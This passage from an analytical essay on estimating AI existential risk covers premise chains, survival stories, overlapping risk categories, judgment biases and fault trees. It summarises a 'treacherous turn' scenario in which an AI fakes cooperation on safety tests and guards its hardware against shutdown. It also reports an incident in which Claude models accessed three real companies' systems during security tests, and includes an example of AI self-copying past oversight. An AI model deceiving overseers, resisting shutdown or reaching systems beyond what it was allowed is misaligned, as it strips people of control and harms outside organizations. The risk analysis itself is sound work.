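That makes about 15 conditions (own count). If each had an 86% chance of being met, given the earlier ones, humanity's chance of survival would be about 10%. A person can therefore be fairly optimistic about every condition and still roughly agree with Soares that ruin is more than 90% likely. But at 98% each, the chance of survival would be 74% (own arithmetic), and some of the conditions look easy to meet. One requires that some people think of themselves as working on alignment and that their work is central to how AGI is developed, and at least the first half of that is already true. Counting the conditions doesn't establish how likely survival is, any more than counting Carlsmith's premises establishes how likely catastrophe is.

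Soares, who had criticized Carlsmith for multiplying too many stages, anticipates the objection that he is making the same mistake in reverse. He agrees that his conditions are correlated and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will handle AGI competently, in which case each of the 15 conditions has a 98% chance of being met. Otherwise, each has a 60% chance. If the conditions are independent in each case, the probability of survival is about 7%. Multiplying the average chance of meeting each condition, about 64%, by itself 15 times gives only 0.1%. Ignoring correlation makes the risk look too large here, whereas in a premise chain for catastrophe it makes the risk look too small.

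Soares concludes that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19 as evidence of how institutions react to a warning. He also acknowledges that his model isn't purely disjunctive. Failing one of his conditions might not be enough for ruin, because a good enough technical solution could make up for a badly run organization.

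The main objection is that Soares's failures, like the entries on a risk list, count as routes to ruin only if each would probably lead there even if the rest went well. For example, an organization might leak its research and lose its lead over competitors. That would be disastrous if alignment takes years of extra work, but perhaps harmless if alignment is easy.

In a reply to Soares's post, a commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, but doesn't state this as a premise. Every route seems to need this step. Titotal also objected that the post equates misaligned AI with existential risk, when an AI might do things we don't want without causing extinction. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the unstated assumption. He argued that human intelligence is a low bar, since evolution never selected for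 scientific ability, and that AlphaGo Zero surpassed thousands of years of human Go knowledge after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint and not a proof.

If it is uncertain whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, the calculation should include that uncertainty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that at least one of Soares's conditions fails and produces a powerful misaligned AI, but only a 50% chance that such an AI could defeat humanity. The risk is then 45%, which is still enormous but half the figure for the list of failures alone (own arithmetic). The argument combines a list of ways to get a misaligned AI, any one of which is enough, with a short chain of steps from that AI to ruin, all of which must happen. Soares may be right that both parts are very likely, but he has to defend them separately.

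### Survival stories

A paper by three philosophers makes the requirements for survival explicit and then calculates the risk from them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both are true, AI destroys humanity. A *survival story* is a way for one of them to be false. The paper divides each premise's failure into two stories, which makes four:

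- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any extremely powerful AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Here, "destroy" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include AI systems gaining political control while leaving people free in their personal lives. The period is a few thousand years, so the question differs from Carlsmith's, which stops at 2070 and counts the disempowerment of humanity.

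Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne find a problem with each story. Rapid progress and heavy investment are evidence against a technical plateau. A lasting ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country has a reason to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Alignment is difficult because people and AI systems may compete for resources, and because humans plan to control systems that may resist control. Oversight has to keep working as the systems become more powerful, but its success may undermine it, because developers who can control today's systems will be tempted to build stronger ones that are slightly harder to control.

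The paper compares the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, each a layer of protection with holes in it. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so the probability is a product:

P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail),

where T, C, A and O stand for the four stories in the order above. A list of ways to survive has become a premise chain for catastrophe, with one premise for the failure of each story.

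The paper works through the results for five imaginary people. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
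| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper describes this as a gap in their estimates of survival, but those estimates are about 34% and 99.99%, which differ by less than a factor of three (own arithmetic). The ratio between the risks is far more informative to someone deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk.

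Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk under 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work. This is a useful consistency check, but it doesn't show that such confidence is misplaced. Bentham's Bulldog, for instance, gave a 91% chance that one of two alignment methods would succeed. The moderate optimist's 6.25% also depends on the number of stories, which is four. With six stories at 50% each, the risk would be 1.6%.

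In another example with invented numbers, suppose there are four survival stories. A technical plateau has a 20% chance of saving humanity, a ban 10%, alignment 60% and oversight 30%, where each chance after the first assumes that the earlier stories have failed. The probability that all stories so far have failed drops from 80% after the first to 72%, then 28.8%, and finally 20.2%. Alignment contributes most to survival in this example, since it saves humanity in 43.2% of all futures, while oversight does so in 8.6%.

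But the 30% must be the chance that oversight works given that alignment has already failed. The paper notes that strategic conflict between AI systems and people would make both alignment and oversight harder. If oversight's chance after alignment failed were only 10%, the total risk would be 25.9% instead of 20.2%. Survival stories therefore need the same kind of updating as Carlsmith's premises, and neglecting it will again tend to make the risk estimate too low.

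### Overlooked stories and omitted routes

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who has written his own premise-based argument, replied to the paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. He praises the method but worries that it overestimates the risk, because humanity might survive in a way the four stories don't cover.

Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and entirely beyond human control. No system takes over, because the others would stop it. Dung compares this to why no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe. No individual is powerful enough, and a large group of people who want to kill or suppress everyone else would find it hard to coordinate. The original paper treats such a standoff as a limiting case of oversight. Dung finds this strained, since people in his example aren't detecting or disabling anything.

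Dung argues that adding a fifth story called "anything else" wouldn't help, because we can't estimate the chance that an unlisted story saves us without some idea of what those stories are. Stretching the definition of oversight has the same problem. If the estimator didn't think about standoffs between AI systems when choosing a number for oversight, the number is too low, even if the definition covers them.

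Dung contrasts survival stories with arguments like Carlsmith's, whose totals are lower bounds on the probability of catastrophe because they omit other routes to it. Every survival story must fail for a catastrophe to happen, but that may not be sufficient, so the probability that they all fail is an upper bound. Dung suggests using both methods to get a range. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

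The check works only if both estimates concern the same outcome. A longer period can only increase the risk, so someone could consistently accept both Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 and the strong optimist's 0.01% over thousands of years only if nearly all of Carlsmith's catastrophes left people with enough personal autonomy to count as surviving. Both totals are bounds only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right. An overconfident estimate of alignment could make the supposed upper bound too low, even if the list of stories is complete.

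In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and they are happy to add a story about multiple AI systems. But they doubt that the figure is much too high. If you want to estimate how likely a friend is to come to your party, you might consider the chance that he is ill, finds a better party or loses his babysitter. He could stay away for some other reason, but you know enough about parties to have thought of the likely ones.

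The comparison seems too comfortable, because nobody has the experience of living alongside extremely powerful AI that people have of parties. Still, an overlooked story can lower the risk only so much. If the four stories leave a 20% risk, an extra one with a 25% chance of success reduces it to 15%. Getting down to 5% would take overlooked stories with a combined 75% chance of saving humanity after everything else had failed (own arithmetic). A standoff between AI systems may not be that reliable. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the systems might fight, that misaligned ones might destroy humanity even if aligned ones try to stop them, and that aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe reduces their capability.

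The response also mentions that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war because of an AI race, even if neither country ever builds extremely powerful AI. In the model, that future counts as survival, because AI plateaued before becoming dangerous. The estimate can therefore be an upper bound on destruction by powerful AI systems, but not on every catastrophe to which AI contributes.

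### One AI project and many

Carlsmith and Soares might both be partly right if catastrophe requires several things to go wrong within any one AI project, but survival requires every project to avoid catastrophe. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of producing a system that would seize power if it could. If it does, the safeguards have a 20% chance of failing, and if they fail, the system has a 50% chance of seizing power. The risk from this project is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%.

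If there are *n* such projects, each with the same risk *p*, and their outcomes are independent, humanity survives all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per project | 1 project | 10 projects | 50 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

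A project that looks fairly safe on its own can therefore be part of a very dangerous series. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use similar reasoning to dismiss the possibility that powerful AI systems will keep trying to destroy humanity and keep failing by luck. Humanity would have to be lucky again and again over thousands of years.

The formula assumes that each project's risk is independent of the others', which is doubtful for AI projects. Companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar methods to train their systems and test them for safety. A shared method may therefore protect every project or, if it has a hidden flaw, pass that flaw to all of them. In the extreme case, every project uses a method that has a 5% chance of being fatally flawed, and all of them are safe if it isn't. The chance that at least one of 100 projects causes a catastrophe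 is then 5%, the same as for a single project.

A less extreme case falls in between. Suppose the shared method is equally likely to be good, leaving each project with a 1% risk, or poor, leaving each with 9%. The average risk per project is still 5%, but the total risk from 50 projects is about 69%, compared with 92% if they were independent (own arithmetic). For a fixed average risk per project, shared methods make the total lower than the formula gives. But sharing a bad method could raise that average, so shared methods don't necessarily make the world safer.

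The risk per project may also change over time. It could fall if developers learn from earlier projects and use safe AI systems to monitor new ones, or rise if later systems are so powerful that old safeguards no longer work. If the risk started at 5% and halved with each project, even an endless series would have a total risk of just under 10%, whereas a constant 5% risk would eventually make catastrophe almost certain. There is also no obvious way to count projects. A company that updates one system ten times might have run one project or ten, so the estimate should depend on how much new risk each update adds rather than on what counts as a project.

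### Counting premises in podcast interviews

If pessimists needed longer arguments than optimists, that might seem like evidence that catastrophe requires more things to happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) counted the premises in arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between its start in 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to summarize what each guest said and to extract the premises behind each conclusion, including unstated ones. They collected 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

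Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones and 5.33 for neutral ones. The gap between pessimistic and neutral conclusions remained after the researchers controlled for topic, the guest's profession and gender, and time. They suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt obliged to argue more extensively.

Pessimists' and optimists' arguments differ by only about 0.4 of a premise on average. If every premise had a 90% chance of being true given the others, that difference would make the pessimists' conclusions only about 4% less likely, in relative terms (own arithmetic). The averages also cover 107 topics, including education, privacy and copyright, and only 209 of the conclusions concerned existential risk.

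A larger problem is that the number of premises doesn't show how they support the conclusion. The language models found 15 premises in the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and eight in the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence (own counts). LeCun's premises form three parallel routes to his conclusion, so if one fails, the other two remain. Yampolskiy's form a single nested argument, which depends more heavily on all of its parts even though it has fewer premises.

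The premises also differ in how uncertain they are. One of Yampolskiy's is that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible, which is so certain that relying on it hardly lowers the probability of a conclusion. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This supports the accuracy of the extraction, but Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether the premises were true or the arguments sound.

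In the study, claims about causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one. Someone who changed their mind about either question would have reason to change their estimate of the risk, regardless of how many premises they used to express it.

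## When a list counts the same catastrophe twice

Suppose an AI company is falling behind a rival and cuts its safety testing from six months to six weeks. Its engineers fail to notice during the shorter testing that the new system has goals they never intended. The system escapes their control and permanently disempowers humanity.

This catastrophe fits three of the four categories on the list from Hendrycks and colleagues, all except malicious use. It is an AI race catastrophe because competition shortened the testing, an organizational one because a company with a stronger safety culture would have kept the longer tests, and a rogue AI one because nobody could control the system that did the damage. Someone who gives each category a probability and adds them up will count this disaster three times, so the total will be too high.

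### The arithmetic of overlapping categories

Suppose an estimator puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 5% from malicious use, 10% from an AI race and 10% from rogue AI. These add up to 25%. But the estimator expects most race catastrophes to resemble the one above, so 8 of the race's 10 percentage points are also counted under rogue AI. If malicious use overlaps with neither, the correct total is 5 + 10 + 10 − 8 = 17%.

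We can check this by sorting the same futures into classes that don't overlap. Misuse accounts for 5%, a race without a rogue system for 2%, a rogue system without a race for 2%, and a race with a rogue system for 8%. The rule for disjunctions works both here, where one disaster has two labels, and in the flood example, where a levee and a dam could both fail in one week.

If the estimator adds organizational risks at 8%, all of it in cases like that of the hurried company, the sum rises to 33% but the total stays at 17%, because the new category contains no new disasters. The correction also becomes easier to get wrong. Race, rogue AI and organizational risks form three pairs, each with an overlap of 8 points. Subtracting all three overlaps from 33% leaves 9%, which leaves out the shared disasters entirely, so the estimator has to add 8 points back to reach 17%.

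Assuming that the original three categories are independent still overstates the total risk. It gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 23%, because it puts the overlap between the race and rogue AI at 1 percentage point instead of 8.

Risks can also be called "independent" in the sense that solving one leaves the others in place. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several credible, independent catastrophic risks, and that making AGI aligned would not deal with all of them. For example, someone could still use an aligned system to dominate the world. Two risks that are independent in this sense can still be statistically correlated and tend to occur together, because a race makes both more likely.

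Sometimes one category contains another completely. Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave 30% for the power-seeking chain and 35% to 40% for AI catastrophe of any kind, so adding his two figures would count the whole 30% twice. Risks under a single heading can also overlap. In their chapter on rogue AIs, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss power-seeking and deception separately, but their story about a "treacherous turn" involves both. In it, an AI system that wants to preserve itself passes its developers' safety tests by pretending to cooperate. Once people depend on it too heavily to turn it off, it secures its hardware against a shutdown. Someone who estimated power-seeking and deception separately would probably have this story in mind both times.

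Even when a list gives no probabilities to add up, repeating a catastrophe can make the danger seem larger than it is. A reader who sees three alarming headings may think there are three separate ways for the world to end, when most of the danger under all three comes from one kind of disaster. Repetition can also give one cause more than its share of attention. If a government appointed one adviser for each of the four categories, three of them might spend their time on versions of the same scenario.

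Listing the same disaster under three headings can be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues chose categories that "warrant intervention", and the same disaster may offer several chances to intervene. Regulators could slow the race, auditors could object to the shorter tests, and researchers could find better ways to detect unintended goals. The repetition is an error only when someone treats the headings as separate amounts of risk.

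### Separating risk factors from routes

Much of the overlap comes from listing risk factors alongside the routes to catastrophe they lead to. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction between existential risks and existential risk factors. His main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war might not destroy humanity's future directly, but it could lead countries to develop terrible weapons and make them less able to cooperate against other dangers.

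Ord measures a factor by how much risk would disappear if the factor were as low as it could be:

contribution of F = P(catastrophe | F at its current level) − P(catastrophe | F at its minimum).

He estimates the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six and thinks that roughly a tenth of it would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other. By these estimates, war contributes more than one percentage point, which is more than many dangers that could end civilization by themselves. But the one in six already includes war's contribution, which consists of the pandemics, AI disasters and other catastrophes that a war would make more likely. Adding it to the estimates for those dangers would count the same risk twice.

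Contributions can also add up to more than the whole risk. Suppose the 8 points for the hurried company require both a race and a weak safety culture. Ending the race would remove all 8 points, and so would fixing the culture. Each factor therefore contributes 8 points, and the contributions sum to 16, although making both changes would remove only 8. These figures are correct as long as nobody reads them as shares of a total.

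A factor's contribution may also be smaller than the probability of catastrophes that involve it. In the example, race catastrophes have a probability of 10%, but ending the race wouldn't necessarily lower the risk by 10 percentage points. Some companies would cut their testing even without a rival, and some would miss the dangerous goals even with six months to look for them. If a quarter of the race catastrophes would have happened anyway, ending the race would lower the risk by only 7.5 points.

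Hendrycks and colleagues discuss their risk categories one at a time and then describe how they "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another". In one of their scenarios, an intense race and poor organizational safety lead a research team to mistake progress in general capabilities for progress in safety. The mistake speeds up development, which intensifies the competition and leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. Eventually a company releases a very powerful system and loses control of it. Because the race is both a cause and a result, an estimator can't simply assign the disaster to whichever category came first.

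In another scenario, a military arms race makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous. This might not make a loss of control more likely, but it would make it deadlier. If the chance of losing control of AI systems were 20% either way, but the chance that this led to an existential catastrophe rose from 10% to 50% because the systems controlled weapons, the overall risk of such a catastrophe from losing control would rise from 2% to 10%.

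Malicious use is also connected to the other categories. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that severe misuse could destabilize society and so make other risks more likely. They also describe a malicious person giving an AI agent ambitious goals and very little supervision, which are ideal conditions for a power-seeking system. A resulting catastrophe would be both misuse and rogue AI. If it accounted for 1 of the 5 percentage points for misuse in the worked example, and had nothing to do with a race, counting it only once would lower the total from 17% to 16%.

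### Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026

Real incidents can be just as hard to assign to one category. On July 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The tests asked the models to find hidden information in simulated networks. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that worked on the tests, had left them with access. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. Two of the organizations were unaware until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

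None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, but they raise the same question of classification. The strongest case is for calling them organizational accidents. The earliest incidents dated back to April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic added extra monitoring in July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

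It is less clear whether they also belong under rogue AIs. Anthropic found no evidence that any model was "pursuing a goal of its own", according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. By Anthropic's account, the models did what the tests asked, and mostly did so because they wrongly believed the real systems were part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after recognizing that it had reached a real system, but Opus 4.7 continued after concluding that its environment was probably real. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 had wrongly concluded that the real company was a deliberate part of the test.

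A model without a private goal can still fit the rogue AI category, because Hendrycks and colleagues include systems that pursue a flawed objective too far. A model that attacks a real company to complete an exercise arguably fits that description. But if the model mistakes the company for a simulation, the problem seems to lie more in the test design. These descriptions also come from Anthropic, which ran the tests, trained the models and judged what they believed. An outside reviewer with the same records might classify the cases differently.

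Other lists would classify the incidents differently. Under the EU's Code of Practice, both cyber offence and loss of control could apply. These accounts contain no evidence that a person intended the attacks or that competition caused the misconfiguration, so there is little reason to add malicious use or an AI race as categories. Even so, an analyst who recorded each incident once as an accident, once as a loss of control and once as a cyberattack would have nine entries for three incidents, and someone who later counted the entries could mistake them for nine separate incidents.

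### How splitting a category changes people's estimates

The total can be too high or too low even when none of the categories overlap. Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates depend on how finely a list divides the possibilities.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong into branches. Their full diagram of why a car might fail to start had six named branches, such as battery, fuel and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full diagram, while two other groups each saw a shorter version with only three of the named branches and "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

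*Facts vs. Fears*, a later paper by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the results. Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and a total of 39% under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. For a group whose tree lacked those three branches, "all other problems" should therefore have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. These students assigned the rest of the 39% to the three named branches still on their tree.

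Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two in the 1978 experiments, people judged that kind of problem to be more important, although the split added no new way for a car to break down.

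Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are the two alternatives, the judged probability of A is

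P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. *Unpacking* a description means naming the possibilities inside it. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" unpacks "death from a natural cause". The theory holds that the unpacked description usually has more support, even though it covers exactly the same deaths.

Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" has a support of 9, which gives a judged probability of catastrophe of 10%. If someone then names three kinds of catastrophe with a support of 0.6 each, the total support for catastrophe rises to 1.8 and its probability to about 17%, even though nobody has discovered a new danger. If someone instead names ways humanity might avoid catastrophe, and this raises the support for that side from 9 to 14 while the support for catastrophe stays at 1, the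 probability of catastrophe drops to about 7%. A list of risks and a list of survival stories may therefore move the same person's estimate in opposite directions.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 physicians at Stanford, who read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses named. All of them knew that the patient had exactly one condition, so their answers should have added up to 100%. With the short list, "none of the above" received 50% on average. With the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69%. Gastroenteritis, which appeared on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%.

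Two psychological mechanisms might produce this. Naming a diagnosis can remind a physician of something they had forgotten, and it can draw attention to a possibility they already had in mind. An experiment with 52 physicians in Tel Aviv isolated the effect of attention. Each physician read about the same heart attack patient and judged the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome for the patient | Average judged probability |
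|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Survives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

The extra 64 points seem to arise because each physician gave too much weight to the outcome named in the question and too little to the others, which the question didn't specify. Double counting can't explain them, because the patient will have exactly one of these outcomes. Forgetfulness can't either, because physicians don't need to be reminded that patients can live for between one and ten years.

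The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, half judged the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay, giving an average of 78%, and the other half judged his chance of dying, giving an average of 21%. The sum of 99% counts against the idea that people exaggerate whatever an interviewer asks about. It also fits the formula above, under which two probabilities judged using the same pair of descriptions must add up to 100%.

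Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take a question as a hint that the possibility is fairly likely. They told people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit conveyed no information about families, but the average percentages still added up to more than 100%. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared several explanations of the car experiment and found that how easily people can think of causes biases their estimates. They also found that uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to can make the problem worse. This uncertainty seems especially relevant to AI lists, where a cyberattack might belong under several headings.

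Unpacking can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a head scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. 20% said yes when the description mentioned sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did when it also included four more alarming possibilities. Karmarkar (2022) cites similar effects on judgments about financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts.

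These experiments, none of which asked about AI, show that people give inconsistent answers. They don't show whether the packed or the unpacked answer is more accurate, so they don't establish that long risk lists lead to exaggerated estimates. In Tel Aviv, the physicians' estimates were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature for all four outcomes, so focusing on one possibility did lead them to overestimate it. But if a short fault tree leads mechanics to overlook ignition trouble, a longer one corrects an error. There are no frequencies for AI catastrophes that could show whether a longer list exaggerates the risk or corrects an underestimate. The effect can also reverse. When Macchi and colleagues asked some people how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others how likely it is that gasoline does, the average answers added up to less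 than 100%.

### Three ways to avoid counting twice

One remedy is to sort outcomes into classes that don't overlap, based on the first event after which humanity can no longer recover. An estimator could use four classes: people deliberately cause the catastrophe with AI, AI systems cause it against the intentions of the people running them, it happens in some other way, or there is no existential catastrophe. The case of the hurried company belongs in the second class, whatever led up to the escape. In the worked example, the probabilities would be 5%, 10%, 2% and 83%, and the first three would add up to 17% without any correction for double counting.

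The drawback is that no heading mentions the race, which plays a part in 10 of the 17 points. Of those 10, 8 are now under AI systems and 2 are under "some other way". The estimator also needs a rule for difficult cases. If a terrorist releases an AI agent that then ignores its instructions and does something far worse, one person might classify the result as deliberate and another as a loss of control. This disagreement changes the sizes of the classes but not the total, as long as each estimator counts the disaster only once. Gradual catastrophes are harder to classify because there may be no single event that settles the outcome, for example if institutions weaken over decades, as in Kasirzadeh's account.

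Another remedy is to keep the original categories and subtract the overlaps. The estimator asks how likely a race catastrophe would be to involve a rogue system. An answer of 80% gives an overlap of 80% × 10% = 8 percentage points. The estimator can check this by asking how likely a rogue AI catastrophe would be to involve a race. Since both categories have a probability of 10%, the two answers should match. If they don't, the estimator has to revise at least one of the estimates.

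Subtracting the overlaps keeps the familiar headings, but the number of judgments grows very quickly as the list gets longer. The eight risks in the *International AI Safety Report* would have 28 overlapping pairs and 247 overlaps in total (own arithmetic), with almost no evidence for most of them. A shortcut is to go through the list in order and estimate how much each category adds to the ones before it. In the worked example, misuse comes to 5 points, the race adds 10 and rogue AI adds only 2. If rogue AI came before the race, it would add 10 and the race would add 2. The total is 17% in both cases, but a reader who saw "rogue AI: 2%" out of context would badly misunderstand it.

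Another approach is to classify each catastrophe separately by cause, actor and harm. For the hurried company, the cause would be competition, the actor an AI system, and the harm the disempowerment of humanity. There is then no need to choose between "AI race" and "rogue AI", because the first names a cause and the second an actor. The MIT repository classifies causes and harms separately in much this way. This approach also makes the Anthropic incidents easier to describe, since the main cause was a misconfiguration, the actors were AI systems, and the harm was unauthorized access to real organizations.

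Each scale covers the same 17 percentage points, so adding a figure for competition to a figure for AI systems would be double counting again. Categories within a single scale can also overlap. The hurried company had both a rival and a weak safety culture, so the estimator must either choose one main cause or let the causes sum to more than 17%. Separate totals also don't show which causes go with which harms. With four causes, three actors and five harms, showing that would take 60 probabilities, one for each combination.

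| Remedy | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partition by the event that settles the outcome | Probabilities that add up directly | Hides contributing causes; needs a rule for mixed and gradual cases |
| Subtraction of overlaps | The original categories | Requires many joint estimates with little evidence |
| Separate scales | Cause, actor and harm | Needs many combinations; totals on different scales must not be added |

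The partition seems best for someone who wants a single number, because it requires the fewest guesses. The estimator can offset much of its drawback by noting that a race is involved in 10 of the 17 points, which uses one scale without filling in all 60 combinations. Subtraction is more useful for repairing a list that already has probabilities, especially if only one or two of its overlaps are large.

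These remedies deal with double counting but not with the effect of unpacking, since the Tel Aviv physicians' estimates added up to 164% even with a perfect partition. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that clinicians divide up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. An estimator who follows that advice would divide the 83% for "no catastrophe" into separate survival stories, rather than set it as a single line against a dozen vivid catastrophes, and then check whether their estimate of the catastrophes had changed.

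## Models that combine chains and lists

A single premise chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe, while a list of routes doesn't show what each one requires. Safety engineers face both problems with nuclear reactors, which can fail in several ways, each requiring several things to go wrong. They model these failures with fault trees and event trees, and some AI researchers have adopted both.

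### Working backward and working forward

A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and works back to its causes through two main kinds of gate. An "and" gate requires everything directly below it to happen, while an "or" gate requires only one of the things below it. The analyst traces each cause back to its own causes, stopping at events simple enough to estimate. The analyst then calculates from the bottom up, multiplying conditional probabilities at each "and" gate and applying the rule for overlapping events at each "or" gate.

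An *event tree* starts with a first event and works forward. For example, if an AI system has copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control, the developer might have a 70% chance of noticing in time and, after noticing, a 90% chance of shutting down every copy. The tree then has three endings: the developer notices and stops the copies (63%), notices but can't stop them all (7%), or doesn't notice in time (30%). Some copies survive in the last two, so the probability of survival is 37%. Multiplying that by the probability of the first event gives the risk from this one starting point.

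An event tree avoids double counting because each possible future reaches only one ending. The earlier table of the ways Carlsmith's chain might first break is in effect an event tree without its one catastrophic ending. Drawn as a fault tree, his argument would be a single "and" gate with six inputs.

Jackson and colleagues say the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They think the approach needs significant changes before it can work for AI. Engineers can usually specify in advance how a reactor might fail, but a language model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

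### A small tree with a common cause

The mixed case in the EA Forum entry needs both gates: C1 and C2 together cause a disaster, and so does C3 alone. In an invented example, C1 is that a misaligned AI system escapes its developer's control, C2 is that people are unable to stop such a system from taking over, and C3 is that someone deliberately uses AI to cause an existential catastrophe. If C1 has a probability of 50% and C2 has a probability of 40% given C1, the first route has a probability of 20%. The second route, C3, has a probability of 10%. If the routes are independent, the conditions for both are in place in 2% of futures, and the total is

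0.20 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.28.

But the routes may have a common cause. Suppose AI companies compete intensely in half of all futures, and that this competition makes both routes much more likely. Within each row of the table, the routes are still independent.

| | Share of futures | First route | Second route | At least one route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | 50% | 35% | 18% | 46.7% |
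| No intense competition | 50% | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |
| All futures | 100% | 20% | 10% | 26.8% |

Each route is as likely overall as before, but the total risk has fallen from 28% to 26.8%. Competition makes the two dangers more likely to occur together, so the overlap grows from 2% to 3.2%, and a future with both dangers counts only once. Competition still increases the risk, which is nearly seven times higher with it than without it.

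Within a route, a common cause instead raises the risk, as it did for the six safeguards in the careless and careful worlds. If C1 and C2 are independent, with probabilities of 50% and 40%, the first route is 20% likely. If they are 80% and 70% likely with competition, and 20% and 10% likely without it, their overall probabilities stay the same but the route becomes 29% likely. If C3 is still 18% likely with competition and 2% likely without it, the total risk rises to 33.9%.

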